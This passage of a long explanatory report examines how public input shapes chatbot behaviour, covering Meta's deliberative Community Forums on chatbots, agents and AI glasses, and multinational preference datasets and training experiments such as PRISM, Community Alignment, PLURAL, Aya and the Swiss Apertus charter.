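To find out, OpenAI would need a comparison model trained on the April wording. It could then ask both models for speeches and essays about real politicians and policies, all for a broad audience, and count the refusals. An easier test would be to give the Model Spec Ranker the same sets of answers with each wording and see whether its ranking changed. OpenAI's automated method already tested proposals in roughly this way, but it measures how a model interprets a rule when given the text, and a chatbot trained on the rule might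 behave differently.

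## Meta's deliberative polls on chatbots and AI agents

OpenAI turned down some of its participants' requests partly because people had judged single answers without considering the wider effects. Meta has tried a method meant to avoid this problem. In its Community Forums, people read about a subject, discuss it in small groups and question experts before giving a final opinion. Meta has held forums on chatbots (2023), AI agents (2024) and AI glasses (2025), and joined five other companies in a further forum on agents. It credits the 2023 forum with several product decisions, but in its accounts of the forums it doesn't mention training a model on the results.

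### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. Organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it helped change Mongolia's constitution. According to Democracy Technologies, whose reporter observed the 2023 forum, Meta was the first private company to start a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its own products.

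For that forum, the polling firm YouGov first surveyed about 4,000 people each in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third said they would be interested in online discussions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers invited 3,974 of these people and kept another 1,502 as a control group. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 people in the control group completed both surveys without seeing the briefing or joining any discussion.

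Participants received a 50-page pack on the forum and how chatbots work, and saw arguments for and against the 38 proposals they would rate. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing materials. Over a weekend in October 2023, participants met by video in groups of about 8 to 12, in two sessions of roughly three hours. Software ran the discussions, keeping a queue of speakers, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and nudging people who had said nothing. The groups also chose questions for a panel of six experts. Afterwards everyone answered the survey again.

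The software only partly succeeded. Many people didn't realise they could end their 45-second turns early, so groups sat in silence, and some participants kept their cameras off and never spoke.

The control group is there because opinions can change for other reasons, such as a news story that breaks between the two surveys. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group. The discussions then account for 8 points of the rise, not 12. (The changes reported below are the participants' own, before any such subtraction.)

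The results differ from those of an ordinary survey partly because fewer people are guessing or have no opinion. The share of Germans who didn't know whether a chatbot made for amusement should prefer edgy answers to inoffensive ones fell from 19% before the 2023 forum to 5% afterwards. The share who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces false or nonsensical output rose from 40% to 60%.

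Participants were still far from expert. In Brazil only 33% could define a hallucination after the weekend, and no more than 41% in any country could say what kind of data developers use to train language models. Their final answers are better described as considered than as well informed. Chang and colleagues add that an unchanged opinion can still be a considered one, since the person kept it after hearing the arguments against it.

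### What people in four countries wanted from chatbots

Each country had its own sample and deliberated in its own language, so Chang and colleagues treat the forum as four separate polls on the same questions. The table gives the percentage in favour before and after deliberation for proposals that had large changes in support or closely concern how a chatbot behaves.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
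|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users in every reply that they are talking to a bot | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Tell them periodically | 19 → 22 | 27 → 35 | 29 → 43 | 27 → 37 |
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
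| Stop chatbots with an entertaining personality answering questions outside that role | 42 → 48 | 41 → 49 | 41 → 56 | 43 → 58 |
| Train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

Support fell most for a reminder in every reply, dropping about 15 points in both Spain and the United States. By the end, people had mostly decided that a notice at registration or an occasional reminder was enough, and at most 5% in any country thought disclosure was unnecessary. No single schedule had majority support in any country.

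A majority in every country accepted a chatbot that was as humanlike as possible if users knew they were talking to a chatbot. If users didn't know, support ranged from 15% in Germany to 24% in Brazil. Spaniards changed their minds most about whether chatbots should be humanlike at all, with support rising from 38% to 54%.

The countries still differed widely on some subjects. After deliberation, 65% of Brazilians but only 32% of Germans would let a chatbot use people's online activity to personalise its replies. When the proposal required the user's permission, support was 83% in Brazil and 58% in Germany. A company could therefore satisfy a majority in both countries by asking users first, but an average of the four countries would not have shown this.

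The proposal on romance is the most relevant to training because it specifies what a developer should train a chatbot to do. At least 73% supported it in every country, and only about 37% thought informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". But in Brazil, 78% wanted the limit on romance and 64% agreed that people should be free to use chatbots however they wish within the law, so at least 42% must have supported both. People rated most proposals separately and didn't have to say which should take priority when two conflicted, so a developer would have to decide.

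Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. With 38 proposals in four countries, there are about 150 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold seven or eight would look significant even if nobody had really changed their mind. Meta also overstated the largest change. Its governance director, Broxmeyer, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that participants' perspectives had changed "by as much as 20.5%", but the largest change in a country's support for any proposal was 16 points. The 20.5% figure matches the rise in the share of Germans who knew what a hallucination was.

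### AI agents in five more countries

In October 2024 Meta held a similar forum on AI agents in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, partly to hear from people outside richer countries. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists 887 participants. The control group had 1,033 people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The five countries again deliberated separately.

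Participants considered 19 proposals. They wanted to make active choices about what an agent remembers, instead of having memory on by default or being asked only once. They also preferred an agent that asks clarifying questions before producing anything, and were less comfortable with one that completes tasks without making clear what it is doing. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they wanted to know when an agent was detecting their emotions and responding in a humanlike way.

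Participants also favoured agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. This finding is useful to a company that sells one assistant worldwide, but it is hard to train on. A Nigerian who asks for a culturally adapted agent might want local examples, a more formal tone or different advice about marriage, and each would need different training data.

A year later, Stanford's lab ran the Industry-Wide Forum, the exercise on AI agents that drew on the sixth round of the Global Dialogues. Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part, and 503 members of the public in the United States and India deliberated. The Collective Intelligence Project was among the outside groups that checked the briefing materials for balance.

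People in both countries were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. During the discussions they became more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to get approval before finalising an action. As in 2024, people wanted cultural adaptation, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to ask about their preferences and not infer them from location or language. A developer could train on that quite directly, for example by rewarding an agent for asking an Indian user about dietary rules before it orders food and penalising it for guessing.

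The companies' public responses were less specific. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", meaning that the public agreed with what Cohere was already doing. Meta's page on the forum does not mention any change to a product or model. Stanford planned another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies.

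### Who should control AI glasses

Meta also held a forum on AI wearables in November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Stanford counted 319 American and 261 Indian participants, but Meta gives the total as 550. The table again shows the percentage in favour before and after the forum. The figures come from the Stanford lab's reports on India (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) and the United States.

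| Proposal | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 53 → 39 | 18 → 16 |
| The user controls when the glasses process and capture | 81 → 81 | 73 → 86 |
| The AI assistant decides how people can use the glasses in public | 62 → 50 | 22 → 20 |
| Governments decide how people can use them in public | 65 → 74 | 32 → 39 |
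| People decide for themselves how to use them in public | 73 → 71 | 59 → 68 |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people can use them there | 75 → 80 | 63 → 80 |

Indians became much less willing to let the glasses make decisions. Americans were already unwilling, and their opposition to glasses that decide what to capture rose from 55% to 73%, mostly because undecided people came to oppose them. In both countries, participants worried about recording bystanders who hadn't agreed to it. They made an exception for people with disabilities, who might need the glasses to interpret their surroundings without asking permission each time.

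Indians supported government rules for public places slightly more than individual choice, while Americans clearly preferred individual choice. Meta could respond to much of this by adding settings, such as a switch that stops the glasses from processing anything, without retraining a model. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says only that the product teams "receive briefings on this work".

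### What Meta did with the answers

When Meta announced the 2023 forum, it connected the exercise with its models. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Nick Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that companies put "values" into a model to guide it and that these should reflect different views in society. He hoped the forum would "help inform our own modeling infrastructure". When the results came out, Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams had been reviewing them because the results could help plan future work.

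*Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, which Meta updated in March 2026, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Meta writes that the results helped shape "some of the most foundational choices to date" in its generative AI products, and gives three examples, on disclosure, memory and the default style of its agents.

The first is that participants' wish for transparency "has guided" features such as user notifications. However, Meta already had such features. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), published the month before the forum, describes an information screen shown before an AI chat and tools that help people recognize when they are interacting with generative AI. The forum may have led Meta to extend or keep these features. To show that the forum changed them, Meta would have to say which notifications it added or reworded afterwards.

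Meta reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations to offer the best experience, as long as people know about it. Support for that proposal was between 74% and 84%. But a version that also let people see and delete their chat history was more popular in all four countries. Meta omits that condition from its sentence about the consensus, though it mentions user controls elsewhere on the page.

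In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI for advertising. The privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that this was part of a deliberate strategy to normalise more surveillance-based marketing. The forum's consensus can't settle that dispute, because the proposals were about using conversations for "the best user experience" and none mentioned advertising. Someone who wants a chatbot to remember a nut allergy may not want the same conversation to determine which adverts they see, even if Meta tells them about it.

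In the third and most concrete example, Meta says the forum helped a team of design and product experts decide that its agents should start with "a more neutral user experience". This fits the results, since about two-thirds of people in Germany, Spain and the United States, and 73% in Brazil, wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. Meta is claiming that the forum influenced a specific decision, but it doesn't date the decision, describe the previous default or explain how it made the agents more neutral. It could have used training or just changed the agents' standing instructions.

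Meta doesn't mention the limit on romantic conversation, although this was the proposal that asked for a change in training and it had strong support in every country. Nor does its page on the 2024 forum credit the participants with any change. There Meta describes the findings as support for "a vision for personalized AI", which was the direction it already wanted to take. (Meta has also collected preference data in several countries, but as a separate project.)

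Meta has been more specific about the effect of an earlier forum, held in 2022 with over 6,000 people in 32 countries. That forum was about bullying in the metaverse, not model training. Meta said it "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a speech-detection tool for the company's virtual worlds. For chatbots, the evidence that a forum changed anything consists of Meta's own statements, which are about product design.

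### How far the samples represent each country

The forums had more participants per country than most other consultations. In 2023 each country had between 336 and 414, which for a random sample would mean a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The 2024 forum averaged 177 per country, which would mean a margin of about 7 points. Meta's results can therefore support a comparison between Brazil and Germany, while the much smaller samples in most countries in OpenAI's survey and the Global Dialogues are barely enough for one.

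These weren't random samples, though. YouGov draws on people who have signed up to answer surveys, and only about one in ten of those it interviewed in 2023 attended the forum. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and think they generalise to each country's population. But this weighting can't correct for an interest in AI, and 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Seven months earlier, only about 60% of all Americans had heard of ChatGPT. Comparing participants with the control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members had also said they were interested in taking part.

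Having too many users in the sample would probably have had only a modest effect on most subjects, since users and non-users generally agreed. The main exception was in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 points more in favour of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. If users were overrepresented there, the American public probably wanted stricter limits on romantic use than the forum's results suggest.

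Local-language discussion is another advantage, particularly over OpenAI's survey, which required everyone to read English. Brazilians, for example, could follow the arguments and reply in Portuguese. The 2024 forum held discussions only in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so Nigerians couldn't take part in Hausa or Yoruba, nor South Africans in Zulu. The Indian wearables sample, which deliberated in Hindi, was 62% male and only 18% rural, although most Indians live in rural areas. Those figures make it hard to accept Stanford's description of the sample as representative of the general population.

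### Who sets the questions and who has to answer

Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics for the 2023 forum together with Stanford. Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that when governments choose the topics, "a ceiling has been set" on the deliberation before anyone has recruited participants. The same applies when a company chooses them. Participants could raise anything in discussion but could only vote on proposals that others had written, whereas the Americans who worked on Anthropic's constitution could add their own.

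Meta helps develop the briefing materials, which could also tilt the results. In all four countries in 2023, and all five in 2024, more people thought AI had a positive impact after deliberating than before. In Nigeria the share rose from 77% to 89%. Meta benefits from that change, but some results suggest that the materials did not simply promote AI. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%, and the share in Spain rose by about as much. In the wearables forum, only 24% of Americans said companies should decide how people use AI glasses in public.

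The more serious objection is that Meta doesn't have to act on the results. Democracy Technologies found that some participants in 2023 weren't sure why Meta was consulting them or what would happen afterwards, and there was no agreement in advance on how to respond. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called this "a fair question" and said that the company's commitment was "very real". Governments often promise only to consider the recommendations of a deliberative process, but voters can punish a government that ignores them.

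Stanford and Meta later responded to such criticism by announcing several changes in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta would publish more about how it used the results and support independent researchers in studying the data, and the lab would hold calls with past participants. Meta has partly kept the first promise. Its page on the 2023 forum gives the three examples, but its page on the 2024 forum, updated 17 months after the event, still gives only findings.

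Meta says it designed the 2023 forum to provide direction on basic values, which it can return to over many years and many product decisions. That is reasonable for a question such as how humanlike a chatbot should be, because the answer may outlast any one model. But it also means Meta has no deadline for acting on the results, so outsiders can't tell a principle it is still considering from one it has dropped.

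An advance commitment would remove that doubt without giving participants complete control. Meta could have promised, for example, to adopt any proposal that at least 70% of people supported in all four countries after deliberation, or to publish its reasons for refusing. Four of the 2023 proposals would have qualified. Two were about using past conversations, one was that informational chatbots should give consistent and predictable answers, and one was the limit on romance.

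## Training models on preferences collected in several countries

A developer that accepted the limit on romance would still have to turn it into training examples. Preference data avoids this step, because people choose between actual answers and a model can learn directly from their choices. Researchers have collected such data in several countries and trained experimental models on it, but none of these experiments changed a deployed model. The researchers found that people disagree widely about which answers are best, though much of the disagreement is within countries. In the laboratory, models trained for different countries behaved differently, but they differed much less than the countries did.

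### How pooling erases a smaller country's preference

Suppose a user asks for help deciding what to do about a frail parent. Answer A compares care homes, while answer B starts by asking which relatives could take the parent in. A developer collects 800 ratings in a larger country, where 75% of people prefer A, and 200 in a smaller one, where 90% prefer B. A reward model fits these choices best when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of (number preferring A / number preferring B).

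| Training data | Prefer A | Prefer B | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger country only | 600 | 200 | +1.10 |
| Smaller country only | 20 | 180 | −2.20 |
| Both, pooled | 620 | 380 | +0.49 |
| Both, with equal weight (per 1,000) | 425 | 575 | −0.30 |

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the pooled result. Training includes a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. In theory, ideal training would multiply the chatbot's original odds of giving A instead of B by e^(lead/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, a lead of 0.49 multiplies the odds by more than 130. A chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would then give A about 99% of the time, even in the country where 90% of people wanted B.

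Giving the countries equal weight would make the chatbot give B about 95% of the time, although three-quarters of people in the larger country wanted A. To serve both countries, the developer has to train two models or train one to use clues about where the user lives, such as the language of the request.

Most of the experiments below use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO aims at the same result as training with a reward model, so pooling preferences has the same effect. Bachmann and colleagues point out that developers usually combine conflicting preferences implicitly, if they do so at all. In this example, the larger country's preferences prevailed because it had more raters, not because anyone decided that they should.

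### PRISM and who gets to pick the best model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 recruited people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Most people held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the ratings reflect people's own views.

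The models' ranking depended on who did the rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the order of the top ten models varied greatly, and some of the regional groups can't have been much bigger than 100. People also chose their own topics, so a model could lose places in a region because people there asked about something it handled badly.

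Differences between individuals are easier to establish. Kirk and colleagues found groups of people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, but preferred different answers.

They also simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody, using only the American and British samples. In the American simulation, a model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the whole population less well than one chosen by a representative group of 100 people. Letting 100 white people choose seemed to raise the average rating across the population but left non-white people worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed. Even the most popular of the four models had only a 45% chance of being an American's favourite.

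PRISM's participants came from many countries but did not represent the world's population. The American and British samples, matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender, had at least 300 people each and together made up 40% of the total. All participants had to speak English, and they were whiter and better educated than people worldwide. Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, but other researchers later did.

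### Why ordinary answers hide people's differences

Meta released its preference data in 2025. Before collecting it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether the usual way of generating answers gives people enough variety to choose from (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in their own language and picked one of four answers to each. Three answers represented different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's normal reply.

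Most of the requests tested two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious to secular and rational, the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country, the average person was near the middle of both dimensions, but many people were near the ends of both, in each of the four possible combinations. An answer that suited the average Indian would therefore be wrong for many Indians.

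The models varied far less than people did. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models the same requests, and nearly all the answers in English leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The models' tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards tradition and security in Hindi.

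This matters for training because people can only choose from the answers they see. Suppose a bereaved person wants a reply that draws on their faith, and all four answers are secular. Their choice may show which answer has the kindest tone, but it can't show that they wanted a religious one. When a model generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed security values.

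Zhang and colleagues got much more variety by asking one model for all four answers at once and telling it that they should "represent diverse values". Traditional answers then appeared in 60% of the sets of four, and security answers in 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

They then tested the effect on training, using PRISM's opening messages and two Llama models. Fine-tuning towards any of the four values hardly worked with the ordinary answers, as the trained model beat the original only about half the time. With the varied answers, it did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Varied answers from one model also worked better than PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 models.

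In this experiment, GPT-4o rather than a person chose the preferred answers, picking whichever better expressed the target value. It also judged the trained models. The experiment was meant to test whether a model can learn a preference from a given set of answers, and it is a fair test of that, but it isn't evidence about a model trained on the views of Brazilians or Indians. OpenAI's public dataset from its 19-country survey also contains deliberately varied answers.

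The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, whereas PRISM is almost entirely in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. People also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

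A data-labelling platform recruited the annotators, trained them and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. They chose the answers they themselves preferred, so they were more like a consulted public than like the InstructGPT contractors. But they weren't a representative sample of the five countries. The researchers could balance only 2,215 of them by age, gender and ethnicity, and had no such balance for education or region.

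### Training on American and German ratings

The most detailed experiment on who supplies the ratings compares raters from different social groups in two countries. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people, including 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, in English or German, on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. The replies came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

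Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings. The largest gap was on helpfulness, where Germans had about 14% lower odds of giving a higher rating than Americans of the same gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and even that could easily be due to chance. This shows that adding a second country to a sample doesn't necessarily add a different point of view. The comparison was narrow, since the prompts covered a single subject and both countries are rich and Western, and it doesn't show that Germans and Americans want the same chatbot.

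Ratings did differ between other groups. The researchers report that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, but this is also a difference in odds. If women had a 50% chance of rating a reply as toxic, men would have about a 45% chance. By the same calculation, if half of liberals called a reply emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would, and if half of white participants did, about 59% of Black participants would.

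Ali and colleagues then trained models on each group's ratings, keeping the number of ratings equal so that neither side of a comparison had more data. They repeated the training on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1:

- Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.
- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'.
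- Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants'.

All three differences were statistically significant, so it matters who rates the answers, even if the effect is small. The differences are harder to interpret. Black and conservative participants had been more likely to call a reply emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Their ratings may have done less to train the models away from colder replies. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also match white liberals' judgments of emotional awareness more closely. The researchers checked its scores against two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement, but they didn't ask Black participants whether the model trained on their ratings suited them better.

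Technical choices that users never see had larger effects on toxicity:

| Choice | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of another training method, GRPO | 0.139 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above the group's average. The researchers compared it with DPO when training on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

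About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed on about 85% of replies. Training only on replies where all raters agreed reduced toxicity by 0.039 from its level before training, compared with 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples to learn from, which could account for some of the gap. But averaging the ratings, which leaves only one per reply, reduced toxicity almost as much, by 0.229. Preserving how strongly people felt and how many dissented seems to help when pooling ratings.

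Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. Their results support this for toxicity as GPT-4o-mini scores it, in models that started with no safety training. But a less toxic model doesn't necessarily give minorities the answers they prefer. In the care-home example, keeping all 1,000 ratings still produces a chatbot that favours A.

### Models trained for one country at a time

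*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that do separate the data by country. The researchers trained reward models on PRISM ratings from seven countries, starting from a general reward model made by OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that also wrote training data. The table gives the percentage of answer pairs for which each model correctly predicted which answer people from that country preferred. Guessing would score about 50%.

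| Country | General model | Trained on all the country's ratings | Trained with the researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 67.8 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 66.1 |

The general model was barely better than guessing at predicting Mexicans' choices, and training on Mexican ratings helped a lot. For South Africans, training on their own ratings made the predictions slightly worse. The gains may not be due to nationality, because the new models also learned from PRISM's unusual mix of controversial conversations, and ratings from any country might have helped in the same way. Testing how well a model trained on Chilean ratings predicts Mexicans' choices would separate the two explanations.

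Oh and colleagues' method focuses on pairs of answers where a country's raters disagree with the general model, but gives a pair less weight the stronger the disagreement. In its simplest setting, a pair counts for 37% of its normal weight if the general model scores the rejected answer one point higher than the chosen one, and 5% if the gap is three points. The researchers reason that a very large disagreement may be a rater's mistake or a harmful preference. But it may also reflect what distinguishes the country, and the method then reduces its weight based on scores from a model trained on other people's preferences.

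In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a separate Llama chatbot for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They built the training data from the Integrated Values Survey, in which nationally representative samples in 92 countries answered questions about subjects such as family, work and religion. For 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, they used language models to turn the survey answers into invented requests, each with a reply the respondent would probably like and one they probably wouldn't.

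The researchers tested the models on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit, and compared the replies with profiles from an earlier study of managers in 62 societies. Training brought every model closer to its country's profile, with reductions in error ranging from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the error by no more than 6.3%.

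People also noticed the difference in at least two of the three countries where the researchers could recruit enough evaluators. Without knowing which model had written which reply, evaluators chose the trained model's reply as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil they chose it 58% of the time, which could be chance. These percentages probably overstate the difference an ordinary user would notice, because the researchers picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. The evaluators also judged which reply was more typical of their country, not which they would rather receive.

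The five models differed much less than the five countries did. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, or 30% when they were trained to imitate the preferred replies. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a change that all five models shared, such as giving more weight to hierarchy, rather than from anything specific to India or Japan.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained models on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's judgments of real chatbot answers. The models improved moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. The strongest evidence that a country's data changes a chatbot therefore comes from invented conversations based on people who had not been asked about AI.

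*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used Community Alignment to train one model for each of the dataset's five countries to predict which answer a person with a given age, gender, ethnicity, education and political leaning would choose. For the training, another language model made up explanations of each choice in terms of personality, culture and morals. Across tests of personality, values, cultural norms and morality, the models matched the national populations 8.6% better on average than the best alternative. That improvement reflects the explanations as well as the national data. Researchers could use such models to simulate a survey, but predicting what Italians would choose doesn't give them a better chatbot.

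### A constitution from PRISM's participants

Before their conversations, PRISM participants also wrote, in their own words, how an AI should always behave. One wrote that it should be friendly, respectful and able to remember what the user likes. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, had a language model split these statements into single principles. They grouped similar principles with a method designed to represent each body of opinion in proportion to its size, then had the language model summarise each group. They combined the results with principles drawn from the reasons annotators in another dataset gave for their choices.

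The team trained a model on this constitution and compared it with one whose constitution came from annotators' choices alone, without their reasons or PRISM's statements. The two models scored about the same on benchmarks, but the first put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. This is the closest to an international version of the 2023 American experiment, since people from dozens of countries wrote statements that researchers used in training. But the constitution doesn't separate the countries, so principles popular in Britain and the United States had an advantage. The annotators' reasons, which came from the other dataset, may also account for some of the difference between the models.

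### From the laboratory to a released model

These experiments all used open models that the researchers could retrain themselves, and most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. PRISM, Community Alignment and PLURAL are free to download, so a company could have added them to a commercial model's training without announcing it. Zhang and colleagues work mostly at Meta, which makes Llama and a widely used assistant, but they present Community Alignment as a resource for research and don't report that Meta trained either product on it.

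PLURAL reproduces whatever survey respondents believed, so if someone thought bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies that argue for it. Training hardly changed how the five models handled gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the original model's safety training limited the change. They leave it to others to decide whether a chatbot for a country where many people hold such a view should express it. A developer building that chatbot would have to decide, knowing that the many people there who disagree would use it too.

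## Models built by public institutions and volunteers

Some universities and volunteer projects publish their training data and methods, so outsiders can follow a contribution more easily. With a company's models, they often can't tell whether the people behind a public dataset had any effect. Volunteers in 110 countries wrote training examples for Aya, a multilingual model from the research arm of the Canadian developer Cohere, but they wrote answers rather than rules for a chatbot. Swiss researchers trained a model called Apertus on a charter of values, which they had drafted before asking Swiss residents whether they agreed with it.

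### Aya's volunteers

Cohere's researchers ran Aya, a year-long project to collect training examples in languages underrepresented in most datasets. According to *Aya Model* (2024), 2,997 people from 110 countries took part, working in languages they spoke fluently. They wrote prompts and answers from scratch or corrected examples from existing datasets. The resulting dataset has about 204,000 prompts with answers in 65 languages (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, *Aya Dataset*, 2024).

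Cohere used these as example answers for its model to imitate, the same first step that OpenAI took with InstructGPT. The volunteers' work reached the model more directly than a survey answer could, because nobody had to turn an opinion into a rule or a reward. The exception was Wolof, which is spoken mainly in Senegal. Cohere had to leave the volunteers' Wolof examples out of training, so they are in the dataset but had no effect on the model.

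Even in the other languages, the volunteers' examples were a small part of the training data. Most of it came from existing datasets that researchers had translated or used templates to convert into prompts and answers. Cohere reported that Aya did better on most tasks than two earlier multilingual models, mT0 and BLOOMZ. But Aya was also trained on other material that those models lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the volunteers' examples. Cohere's next version, Aya 23, covered 23 languages, leaving out at least 42 of the 65 that volunteers had written in.

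### What an example answer can express

A model trained on many answers written by volunteers will pick up their habits, even though nobody wrote those habits down as principles. For example, if someone asks what to say to a colleague whose father has died, one volunteer might suggest a blessing and a visit to the family, and another a short card. These answers reflect views on how formal a chatbot should be and whether it should assume that people are religious.

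Aya's volunteers had a real but narrow influence on behaviour. They gave Cohere knowledge of their languages and some local manners, but conveyed their views on what a model should do only indirectly. A person can write hundreds of good answers without saying when a chatbot should refuse a request or whether it may take sides in an election. An example also doesn't show whether other speakers of the language would approve of it. With about 46 volunteers per language on average, a few prolific writers could set the model's tone for millions of people.

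*Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) examines Swiss residents' willingness to donate data. It suggests treating data donation to open systems such as Apertus as a form of democratic participation, because residents would help build the system's knowledge of civic life. The data it describes includes the questions people ask before they vote on ballot initiatives. Those questions would show a developer what voters are unsure about, but not whether they want a chatbot to recommend a yes or a no.

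### The Swiss AI Charter and its survey

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built Apertus. They released the first version in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with its data and code. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain that ready-made preference data doesn't generally reflect the values of a particular population. They therefore wrote the Swiss AI Charter, an 11-article document of just over two pages, to guide the model on moral, political and cultural questions.

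Much of the charter, such as the articles on accuracy and preventing harm, would suit a chatbot from any country. Article 7, on collective decisions, is more recognisably Swiss. Under it, the AI should build consensus, prefer local and decentralised solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts".

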